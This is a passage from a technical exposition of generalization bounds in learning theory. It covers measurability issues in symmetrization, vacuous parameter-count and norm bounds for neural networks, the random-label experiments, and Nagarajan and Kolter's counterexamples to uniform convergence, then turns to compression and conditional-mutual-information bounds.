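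The learner can now pick k after seeing the data. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.014 for the first class, 0.020 for the tenth and 0.039 for the millionth. Choosing among the classes therefore adds little to the bound, and a later class raises it mainly through its higher complexity. Any other weights that add up to at most 1 would also work, so a learner can give larger weights to the classes that seem most promising before seeing the data.

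For example, let H_k contain the linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 2^k. If training returns a vector of length 1,000, the learner can use the bound for k = 10, which allows lengths up to 1,024. The single-class theorem can't be applied with a limit of exactly 1,000, because that number came from the data. Neural network bounds that use norms measured after training need the same correction.

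### Suprema that have no probability

The proof also assumes that the largest gap is a random variable, so that the probability of it exceeding ε is defined. This always holds for a countable class, but the supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be a random variable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis made this assumption in 1971.

For most classes, a countable subset can replace the whole class. For threshold rules, the rational thresholds suffice, because for any real threshold a, a rational threshold slightly above a gives the same labels on the sample and has nearly the same true error. Classes that allow this replacement are called separable.

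A well-known counterexample depends on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If it holds, we can order the points of [0, 1], without regard to their size, so that each point has only countably many predecessors. The class contains, for each point, the rule that outputs 1 only on that point and its predecessors, along with the two constant rules. The sets on which these rules output 1 are nested, as they are for thresholds, so the VC dimension is 1.

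Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed and every correct label is 1. For any sample, one of the rules outputs 1 on all the training inputs but on only countably many inputs in total, so it has training error 0 and true error 1. The largest gap between training error and true error is therefore 1 for every sample, although the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality would imply that such a gap is very unlikely in a large sample.

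The proof fails even with one training input x and one ghost input x′. Some rule is right on x and wrong on x′ exactly when x comes before x′ in the special order. For any fixed x, this is true of all but countably many x′, so it has probability 1. For any fixed x′, it is true of only countably many x, so it has probability 0. If the event were measurable, we would get the same overall probability whichever input we averaged over first. Here the two averages are 1 and 0, so the event has no probability, and we cannot assume it is equally likely before and after x and x′ are swapped.

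*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (de Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues, 2026) proves that the counterexample does not need the continuum hypothesis. It replaces the countable sets with a growing chain of Borel sets, which are sets that countable operations can build from intervals. Every set in the chain has probability 0, but every Borel set that contains their union has probability 1. The learner returns the earliest set in the chain that contains all the inputs labeled 1. When every correct label is 1, this learner has training error 0 and true error 1 on a collection of samples with outer probability 1, meaning that every measurable event containing the collection has probability 1. Finite VC dimension therefore does not guarantee that every learner with training error 0 succeeds, even if each rule by itself is measurable. Another learner might still succeed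 on the same class.

With outer expectations, part of the proof works without measurability. The outer expectation of a quantity is the smallest expectation of any random variable that is never below it. *Symmetrization and Measurability* (van der Vaart and Wellner, 1996) develops symmetrization in this setting. Jensen's inequality and the swaps still work, but the later steps that fix the data and average over the signs alone still need a measurability condition, because outer expectations taken one variable at a time can be smaller than the joint one. In the example with x and x′, the joint outer probability is 1, but averaging over x first gives 0.

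### What the machine-checked proofs require

Papers that use symmetrization often assume that the supremum is measurable, as Mallik (2026) does in *Quotient EM under Misspecification*. Liu and Zhang note that this condition holds automatically in their application, where the functions depend continuously on parameters in a compact, finite-dimensional set. A proof in Lean has to derive measurability or list it as a hypothesis.

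*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves McDiarmid's inequality and the bound of twice the Rademacher complexity, with absolute values. Its basic theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, a countable class of measurable functions, and a single constant b that bounds the absolute value of every function. McDiarmid's inequality requires the draws to be independent but not identically distributed.

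A second theorem covers uncountable classes. The parameter space must be separable, meaning it has a countable dense subset, and each function's value at any fixed input must vary continuously with the parameter. The proof then replaces the class with the functions whose parameters are in that subset. The training error is also continuous in the parameter because it is a finite average. To show that the true error is continuous, the proof also uses the common bound b and a technical condition called first countability. Sonoda and colleagues could not find this set of conditions stated in the textbooks.

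The continuity condition excludes threshold rules with the usual notion of distance between thresholds, because the output jumps when the threshold passes the input. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* gives a condition that includes them, also with a Lean proof. It requires the output to be a Borel function of the parameter and the input together, and the correct labels to follow a measurable rule. Symmetrization uses the probability that some hypothesis has a ghost error at least ε/2 above its training error. The combinations of a parameter and two samples with such a gap form a Borel set, and the event is the projection of that set onto the samples. The projection may not be Borel, but a classical theorem guarantees that it has a well-defined probability.

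The paper also shows that requiring the event to be Borel would exclude usable classes. Let A be a non-Borel set that is the projection of a Borel set. The class contains the rule that always outputs 0 and, for each a in A, the rule that outputs 1 only at a. Suppose every correct label is 0. With one training input x and one ghost input y, some rule is right on x and wrong on y exactly when y is in A and differs from x. This event is not Borel, but it has a probability under every distribution, so the symmetrization proof applies to the class.

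## What the argument shows about trained neural networks

A network can satisfy every assumption in the previous section and the argument can still give no useful guarantee, because the set of functions the network can represent is too rich. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by bounding smaller classes of functions, closer to those that training returns.

### Counting parameters

Take a small version of the Inception image classifier, which has 1,649,402 parameters, and train it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard data set with ten categories. At 32 bits per parameter, the class has at most 2^52,780,864 members, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. Leaving out the confidence term, the finite-class bound on the gap is

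√( 36,600,000 / (2 × 50,000) ) ≈ 19

This bound is vacuous, and would still be 3.4 with only one bit per parameter. Chaining removes the dependence on the number format, but its bound is still of order √(p/n) for p parameters, which is 5.7 here before any constants.

Better counting can't fix this in general, because a network with more parameters than examples can often produce every labeling. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, give a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters that fits any labels on any n distinct inputs with k coordinates. It uses the ReLU function, max(x, 0). To build such a network, choose a direction a in which the inputs have distinct positions t_1 < ... < t_n, and thresholds with b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < ... < b_n < t_n. The network computes

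Σ_j w_j max( ⟨a, x⟩ − b_j, 0 )

Only the first term is nonzero on the first input, only the first two on the second, and so on. We can therefore choose w_1 to get the first output right, then w_2 to get the second right, and continue to the end. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 parameters are enough to fit all 50,000 images. With outputs of +1 and −1, the Rademacher complexity of this class is 1, the largest possible value.

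### Training on random labels

Training might still avoid the parts of the class that fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label with a random one and training the same networks with the same settings. The table gives their CIFAR10 results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The last two networks are fully connected, the first with three hidden layers and the second with one, and each hidden layer has 512 neurons.

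| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fit images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

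For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test error is 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the class, the images and the training method has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 0.90, far above the gap with true labels. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the complexity is close to 1 for the matching two-category problem.

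Explicit regularization does not account for the difference either. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. With regularizers on, the ImageNet network still fit about 90% of the random labels. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to converge on random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses these results against the idea that training searches only a simple effective class. If that class were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small, so networks with high test error on random labels would also have had high training error. They had almost none. This rules out a single simple class for all labels, but training could still end in a simpler part of the class when the labels are true. Structural risk minimization allows the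 learner to use a bound for that part if the list of parts was fixed in advance.

### Norms and margins

The size of the weights is one way to divide the class into parts. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extend the margin bound for linear functions to deep networks. For each layer i, let s_i be the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Let b_i be the sum, over the neurons in the layer, of the distance between each neuron's weight vector and a reference vector chosen in advance, which is often zero. For a ReLU network, the spectral complexity is

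R_A = ( Π s_i ) · ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The margin on an example is now the output for the correct label minus the highest output for any other label. If the inputs have length at most r and no layer is wider than W, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error of every network is at most the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term of order

r R_A ln W / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n )

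up to further logarithms. The first part has the same form as the bound for linear functions, with R_A in place of the limit on the weight vector.

The proof first uses symmetrization to get a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp loss. To bound that complexity, Bartlett and colleagues cover the possible weight matrices of each layer. Replacing a matrix with a nearby one changes the layer's output slightly, and the later layers multiply this change by at most their spectral norms. The product of the covers is therefore a cover of the whole network, and Dudley's integral then gives the bound on the complexity.

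The number of neurons enters the formula directly only through a logarithm. Depth can increase the bound much more. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, multiply it by 1,024. Jiao and colleagues review later bounds that use an argument by Noah Golowich to remove one layer at a time by contraction. These bounds apply to networks of any width, but still require limits on the norms and conditions on the depth.

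Bartlett and colleagues divided each training margin by the complexity term in their bound and compared these normalized margins across data sets, rather than using the bound to produce a single error guarantee. For AlexNet on CIFAR10, the raw margins looked similar with true and random labels, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller with random labels. The normalized margins were larger on MNIST, an easier data set of handwritten digits. So unlike the complexity of the full class, this measure depends on the labels.

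A measure can rank these cases correctly and still fail on others. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the training settings. Some measures failed unexpectedly, and others looked promising.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm bounds can grow with sample size even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the sample size n grew, test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten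 times as much data would reduce test error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

One possible explanation was that the network's outputs have sharp bumps around the training examples, which would make the margins misleading. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence for this.

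### A bad data set for every trained model

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether choosing a better class could make uniform convergence bounds informative. They built a problem in which even the smallest useful class gives a nearly vacuous two-sided bound.

Each input has two parts, x = (u_y, v). The first part equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part v is noise with D coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step to increase y times its output on every training example. Its weights become

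w_1 = 2nu and w_2 = Σ y_i v_i

On a new example, the first part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output, which has the correct sign. The squared length of w_2 is about 32n, so the noise contributes a normal variable with variance of about (32/D) · 32n. With n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, its standard deviation is about 1.01. The true error, which is the probability that the noise reverses the output's sign, is therefore about 4 in 100,000.

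On a training example, y_i times the output is about 4 + 32 = 36, because w_2 contains y_i v_i and the squared length of v_i is 32. The training error is therefore 0. If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the 32 changes sign and y_i times the output becomes about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets every reversed example wrong, although it is almost always right on new data.

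The ordinary norm bound is vacuous here. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the complexity term 2Br/(γ√n) is 1.9 at γ = 36 for every sample size, and it is larger for smaller γ.

To rule out every two-sided bound, Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class that could work. Choose any collection 𝒮 of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and keep only the classifiers that training returns on samples in 𝒮. The bound ε must satisfy

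|R(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ ε for every sample S in 𝒮 and every h in this class

where R̂_S(h) is the error of h on S. Removing more classifiers would leave some samples in 𝒮 without a guarantee for the classifier trained on them.

Let S′ be the sample S with its noise reversed. Normal noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S, and each of them lies outside 𝒮 with probability at most δ. For δ ≤ 1/4, both lie in 𝒮 with probability at least 1/2. The classifier trained on S almost always has a tiny true error and an error of 1 on S′. So for some S, both samples lie in 𝒮 and the classifier's two errors differ by nearly 1, which means ε must be nearly 1.

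We cannot discard all the bad samples, because that would remove nearly every sample. The samples that are bad for any single classifier have very little probability, but the same collection 𝒮 must work for every classifier in the class, and each sample is bad for the classifier trained on its reversal. Bounds that give a different value for each classifier have the same problem.

The large gap is in the harmless direction, with the error on the sample far above the true error. A one-sided bound on R(h) − R̂(h) could still be small, since every classifier in the class can have a tiny true error. But Rademacher complexity can't give such a small bound, because 2 Rad(F) bounds the expected largest gap in either direction. When δ is small, the class almost always contains the classifier trained on the reversed sample, whose gap in the harmless direction is near 1. So 2 Rad(F) must also be near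 1, even if we compute it exactly.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two categories were spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the sample size n ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000. Test error fell roughly like 1/√n. To make the bad data set, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, so the new set had the same distribution as the original. The network, which had not trained on these new points, misclassified all of them. Its boundary between the spheres was accurate almost everywhere but bent around the training points.

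Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training data. The sphere experiment supports this for one artificial task but doesn't establish it for images or text, where we usually don't know a transformation that creates a bad data set with exactly the right distribution. The examples also don't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularization.

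### Replacing the trained model in the proof

In the linear example, deleting w_2 leaves an accurate classifier without the irregularities. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this idea into a general method. For a surrogate model q, which may exist only in the proof,

R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = [R(ĥ) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R̂(q)] + [R̂(q) − R̂(ĥ)]

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. The other two brackets measure how much the surrogate differs from the trained model, one on new data and the other on the sample.

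The method still requires us to understand the trained model. In the linear example, dropping w_2 gives the same surrogate, 2nu, for every sample, and this surrogate makes no errors. The last two brackets are then 0, so the first is the trained model's whole true error. We still have to calculate directly how often the noise overcomes the signal.

Negrea and colleagues also give an example in which uniform convergence plays a larger part. Each input is a string of bits, and its label depends on whether most of the bits are 1. The learner applies the correct rule except to the opposites of training strings, formed by flipping every bit, which it mislabels unless they are also in the sample. With 40-bit strings and 10,000 examples, the true error is below one in 100 million. But on the sample of opposite strings, the learner is almost certain to mislabel every string, so uniform convergence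 fails as before.

The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training string at random, trains on the result and averages the errors over all redraws. An opposite string is a problem only if the redrawn bits match it, which has probability 2^(−k) for each training string. Negrea and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of these surrogates with Massart's lemma. For k = 25, their formula bounds the expected true error by 0.002. This is much weaker than the direct bound, but it comes from uniform convergence, which gave no useful bound for the original learner.

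Their other application is linear regression with more coordinates than examples. The learner returns the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly. The surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The surrogates converge uniformly under conditions on the input distribution. The proof takes its bound on the first bracket, which measures the harm from fitting noise, from an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler.

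### Models with zero training error

Another reply keeps the trained model but compares it only with other models that fit the sample perfectly. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a regression problem where this approach works and the usual ones fail.

Each label is a linear function of a few signal coordinates plus noise of variance σ². The inputs also have a huge number of junk coordinates, which are independent of the label and have total variance λ. With enough of them, the junk parts of different training examples are almost orthogonal, each with squared length λ. The learner can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a multiple of that example's junk part to the weights, which barely changes the predictions on the other training examples. A new input's junk part is also nearly orthogonal to those of the training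 examples, so these additions barely affect the prediction there.

If λ grows more slowly than n, the true error of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches σ², the lowest possible squared error. But fitting label noise of size e adds e²/λ to the squared norm of the weights, for a total of about σ²n/λ over n examples. The norm ball that contains the interpolator therefore grows with n.

The largest gap over this ball diverges. Take n = 10,000 and λ = 100, so that the squared radius is about 100σ². In some direction, the sample variance of the inputs differs from their true variance by order √(λ/n) = 0.1. A weight vector in that direction whose length equals the ball's radius has a gap of order 0.1 × 100σ² = 10σ². In general, the gap is of order σ²√(n/λ), and Zhou and colleagues prove that its expected largest absolute value goes to infinity. They expect the one-sided gap to diverge too, but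 do not prove it.

Restricting a two-sided bound to the models that training returns does not help. Suppose there is no signal, and the signs of every example's junk coordinates are reversed. The model trained on the reversed sample predicts the negative of the correct label on each original example, so its squared error there is about (2σ)² = 4σ². Its true error is about σ². Any two-sided bound over typical trained models is therefore at least about 3σ², whereas a bound of σ² would match the interpolator's true error.

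Zhou and colleagues show that the expected largest gap approaches α²σ² when we keep only the weight vectors that have zero training error and are at most α times as long as the shortest such vector. This is the correct value for α = 1, and an interpolator 10% longer than necessary has error of at most about 1.21σ² in the limit. In this problem, low norm and zero training error together ensure a small gap, but neither is enough alone.

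The restriction excludes the model trained on the reversed sample, because that model has high error on the original sample. It also makes the class depend on the data, as in classical analyses of learning without label noise. The swapping argument would therefore need a different form. Zhou and colleagues instead find the worst interpolator directly, using optimization duality.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to linear regression with any normal input distribution. For all interpolators of length at most B, where B is at least the length of the true weight vector, they show that with high probability

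R(w) ≤ (1 + γ_n) · B² E‖X‖² / n

where γ_n goes to zero as n grows. Apart from γ_n, the right side is the square of B√(E‖X‖²)/√n, the usual bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear functions. In the junk-coordinate problem, B² is about σ²n/λ and E‖X‖² is about λ, so the bound is close to σ², as it should be. An earlier general bound had the same form, but with a factor of 200,000 ln³ n in front.

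Koehler and colleagues prove their result with a comparison theorem for normal variables, not a ghost sample. The proof also covers other ways of measuring the weights, such as the sum of their absolute values. It requires normal inputs, although they know of no reason why the result should fail for other inputs. Compared with the surrogate method, the proof identifies low norm as the cause of the small error and covers interpolators that are not quite the shortest. Neither analysis covers the deep networks in the random-label experiments.

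### Limits on bounds computed after training

No matter how a bound depends on the sample and the trained model, it can't be close to the true error in every case. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a million points, and draw the correct labeling at random from all possible labelings. One learner returns a random rule among those that fit its 10,000 training examples. Its true error is about 0.495, because it guesses on nearly all the points. Another learner happens to return the correct rule, so its true error is 0.

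The sample and the returned rule have the same joint distribution for both learners. In each case, the rule is a uniformly random labeling, and the sample gives its values at 10,000 random inputs. A bound computed from the sample and the rule therefore has the same distribution for both learners, so if it is valid for the first, it is usually far too high for the second. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves impossibility results of this kind. These results do not rule out a tight bound for particular data and a particular training method.

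In a related result for linear regression, Bartlett and Long proved that no tight bound on excess error can depend only on the trained predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to their own bound, which also uses the fact that the training error is zero.

### Bounds from short descriptions

Some useful numerical bounds for large networks come from the union bound alone. Fix a code in advance that describes models as strings of bits, with no description being the beginning of another. Give a model with a description of L bits a share δ · 2^(−L) of the failure probability. These shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every describable model satisfies

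R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the finite-class bound with unequal weights, and it needs no ghost sample or random signs. The number of parameters does not matter if the network has a short description. With 50,000 images, a description of 5,000 bytes gives a bound on the gap of 0.53. The bound is vacuous beyond about 18,000 bytes, and the full Inception network above takes 6.6 million.

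Sanae Lotfi and colleagues applied this approach to large language models in 2024 and obtained non-vacuous bounds. These bounds cover the compressed model, which may have a higher error than the original. A bound for text also requires a capped loss and must allow for the dependence between tokens. If we count whole documents as examples, a one-megabyte description and ten million documents give the same 0.53, multiplied by the largest possible loss.

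### Why the training error is low

Even a tight bound on the gap does not explain the training error. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that classical learning theory therefore cannot fully explain the success of general-purpose AI models. They conclude that we can "provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both". A small class prevents overfitting, but the theory does not indicate which small class contains an accurate rule. A class rich enough to fit anything avoids high training error but has no guarantee on the gap.

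Their main support is a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of finitely many inputs, and we have seen its values on some of them. Among all functions that agree with the observations, each possible value at an unseen input occurs equally often. So unless we prefer some functions over others, the observations don't help us predict the rest.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits them, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives 9 at x = 0. The first belongs to the class of linear functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the finite-class bound on the gap is the same for both.

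If the correct function is x, every member of the second class is wrong on most inputs. A member agrees with x only where a cubic polynomial is zero, which is at most 3 of the 19 inputs. If the inputs are uniform, every member therefore has a true error of at least 16/19, or about 0.84. Uniform convergence still holds, so the training error on a large sample would be about as large. If the correct function is the cubic one, the linear class fails in the same way.

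The argument correctly shows that a small gap doesn't imply a low error. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the learner can observe the training error. Someone who fits the wrong class will see a training error near 0.84 and know that the model is poor. But we can't use the theory to predict before training that the error will be low.

The random-label experiments show that large networks can reach low training error on almost any labels, so fitting real images is surprising only if the model has a short description. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten categories, and fewer than 2^40,001 descriptions of at most 5,000 bytes. The probability that any model with such a description fits random labels perfectly is thus below 2^(−126,000). If such a model fits the true labels, the labels have a regularity that the code can express. The union bound then bounds the model's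 error on new images, but no theorem about sampling can explain why images have that regularity.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for short programs that can use all the information available to the learner. They build on Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and which no computer can carry out exactly. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, like the shares of failure probability above. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains additional information about the data.

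The no-free-lunch theorem shows that learning requires some preference, but not that the preference must be for short programs. The evidence that trained networks have this preference is also preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions computable by narrow networks take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. They leave open whether this extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

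## Bounds that keep the second sample and drop the worst case

A bound on the largest gap in a class covers every learner that returns members of the class, even one that picks the hypothesis with the largest gap on each sample. A particular learner's gap may be much smaller. For example, the largest gap over the class of all binary rules can be 1 at every sample size, but if a learner always returns the same rule, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound its gap.

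To study one learner, we can keep the ghost sample and the swaps but leave out the supremum. Draw n pairs of examples (Z_i⁺, Z_i⁻) and toss a fair coin σ_i for each pair. The learner trains on Z_i⁺ if σ_i = +1 and on Z_i⁻ if σ_i = −1, and the other member of the pair is the ghost example. For any hypothesis h, the ghost error minus the training error is

D(h, σ) = (1/n) Σ σ_i [ ℓ(h, Z_i⁻) − ℓ(h, Z_i⁺) ]

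The expected gap of the trained model ĥ is E D(ĥ, σ). If we drew new signs σ′ after training, E D(ĥ, σ′) would be 0, because ĥ would not depend on them. So the whole expected gap comes from the dependence of ĥ on the signs that selected its training data. The supremum in the classical proof allows for any such dependence.

### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, measure this dependence instead. To someone who knows the pairs but not the signs, all 2^n sign vectors are equally likely, so their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is n ln 2. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the average amount by which seeing the trained model reduces it:

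CMI = I(ĥ; σ | pairs) = n ln 2 − H(σ | ĥ, pairs)

where H is the entropy that remains. CMI is high if the model makes it easy to tell training examples from ghost examples. For losses between 0 and 1,

| E [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] | ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

For the proof, fix the pairs and let I be the mutual information between ĥ and σ. For every t > 0,

t · E D(ĥ, σ) ≤ I + ln E exp( t D(ĥ, σ′) )

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because I is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the joint probability of (ĥ, σ) and that of (ĥ, σ′). On the right, the signs are independent of the model, so we can hold ĥ fixed, as in the tail bound for a signed sum. The expectation is then a product of n factors, each at most exp(t²/(2n²)). Dividing by t gives

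E D(ĥ, σ) ≤ I/t + t/(2n)

Averaging over the pairs turns I into CMI, and setting t = √(2n · CMI) gives the bound. The same argument applied to −D gives the bound in the other direction.

A learner that always returns the same rule has a CMI of 0, and the bound correctly gives an expected gap of 0. A learner that stores its whole sample in the model reveals every sign, so its CMI is n ln 2, the largest possible value. The bound is then √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous. A model that reveals 100 of its 10,000 training examples and nothing else has a CMI of 100 ln 2, or about 69, so its expected gap is at most 0.12.

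Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove a sharper bound for learners with zero training error:

E R(ĥ) ≤ CMI / (n ln 2)

This has a short proof when losses are 0 or 1. Such a model can err only on the ghost member of a pair, so each error exposes one sign, and the expected number of errors is n E R(ĥ). The model with 100 exposed examples now has an expected error of at most 0.01. The lookup table from the first section outputs −1 only on training inputs below 0.5, so it exposes the sign of every pair except those with both inputs above 0.5. This exposes three quarters of the signs, so the bound is 3/4, while the true error is 1/2.

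Earlier information-theoretic bounds used the mutual information between the model and the training sample. This quantity can be infinite, since even one real number drawn from a continuous distribution carries infinite information. Once the pairs are known, each training example contributes at most one bit.

CMI controls only the expected gap. A learner that memorizes its data with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns a fixed rule has a CMI of about 0.01n bits and a small expected gap, but one run in a hundred overfits completely. CMI bounds therefore can't guarantee a failure probability below about CMI/n.

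### CMI for VC classes

For every class of VC dimension d, Steinke and Zakynthinou construct an empirical risk minimizer with CMI at most d ln n + 2. It breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the hypotheses, so the labels that its output hypothesis assigns to the 2n inputs determine that hypothesis. The counting lemma limits the number of labelings, and CMI is at most the logarithm of that number. For half-spaces in ten dimensions and 10,000 examples, the bound on CMI is 103, so if the minimizer always has zero training error, its expected true error is at most 0.015.

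A threshold learner's CMI depends on how it breaks ties. Usually an interval of thresholds fits the data equally well, and the learner could choose one whose later digits encode the entire sample. Its CMI would then be nearly n ln 2, even though uniform convergence guarantees a small gap. So a low CMI is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary.

When some threshold rule fits all the labels, a learner that returns the largest training input labeled 1 has a low CMI. The largest such input among all 2n examples is in the training half with probability 1/2. If it is not, the next largest is there with probability at least 1/2, and so on. The entropy of the output, and so the CMI, is at most the entropy of the number of fair coin tosses until the first head, which is 2 ln 2. The bound on the expected error is then 2/n, or 0.0002 for 10,000 examples, about twice the actual value for a continuous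 distribution.

Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every class has a learner with CMI of order d, which would remove the factor ln n for all classes. Haghifam, Dziugaite and Moran (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, refuted this for proper learners, which must return a member of the class. They showed that for some classes, no function of d alone bounds the CMI of any proper learner.

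A variant called evaluated CMI measures only the information in the model's losses on the 2n examples, so digits that don't affect predictions don't add to it. Every empirical risk minimizer over the class has an evaluated CMI of at most d ln n + 2. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) shows that zero training error alone doesn't guarantee a small evaluated CMI, by giving a learner like the lookup table whose evaluated CMI grows in proportion to n.

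Hanneke and Wang (2026) prove a bound of order d on evaluated CMI when some rule in the class fits all the labels, in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*. Their learner shuffles the sample, trains one classifier on each fifth of it and takes a majority vote. For an example in one fifth, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the four classifiers trained on the other fifths err, which is much less likely than a single error. With the best known base learner, the bound is 9,600d, so the resulting error bound is vacuous until n is about 29,000 times d. Whether an improper learner can achieve order d for ordinary CMI is still open.

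### Rademacher complexity of the learner's own outputs

We can also keep the supremum but take it over a much smaller set. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, replace the class with the set Ĥ of all models that the learner would return under the 2^n possible sign vectors. For a deterministic learner,

E [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] ≤ 2 E sup over Ĥ of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h, Z_i⁺)

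The trained model belongs to Ĥ, so D(ĥ, σ) is at most the supremum of D(h, σ) over Ĥ. With the pairs fixed, the signs affect which member of Ĥ the learner returns but not Ĥ itself, as the proof requires, so we can split the supremum as usual. The same argument covers a learner that uses random numbers if we fix those numbers first.

For a constant learner, Ĥ has one member and the bound is 0. For the lookup table, Ĥ contains a table that errs on exactly the inputs Z_i⁺ that are below 0.5 and have sign +1. These are a quarter of the pairs on average, so the bound is 1/2, which equals the table's expected gap. Replacing Ĥ with the class of all rules would give a bound of 1. The swaps don't include the reversed data sets of Nagarajan and Kolter, so their argument against two-sided bounds doesn't apply here. This alone does not make the complexity of Ĥ small.

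For stochastic gradient descent, the smaller set Ĥ can give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Each step uses one training example. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction), a step with a suitable step size multiplies the distance between any two parameter vectors by at most some γ < 1. Two runs that share their last m steps therefore end at most γ^m times as far apart as they were before those steps. Those steps involve at most m signs, so 2^m models are enough to approximate every model in Ĥ to within γ^m times the diameter of the parameter set. For γ = 0.9, a diameter of 1 and n = 10,000 examples, 94 steps bring this distance below 1/(2n). Massart's lemma then bounds the expected gap by about 0.11 for losses between 0 and 1.

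The version with a confidence level is weaker. McDiarmid's inequality does not apply to the trained model's gap, because replacing one example may change the model completely. Sachs and colleagues instead use the largest complexity over essentially all draws of the pairs, with a factor of 4. In the gradient descent example, their bound is 0.38 at 95% confidence if the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the parameters.

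### The models visited during training

Computing Ĥ directly would require training on 2^n samples. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, use a set that one run produces: the models W that the optimizer passes through. This set changes under swaps, so they have to assume that it changes slowly. If we replace J training examples, every model selected from the old set must have a counterpart in the new set whose loss on any example differs by at most βJ, on average over the optimizer's randomness. For any J that divides n, they prove

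E sup over W of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ 2 E Rad_J(W) + 2Jβ

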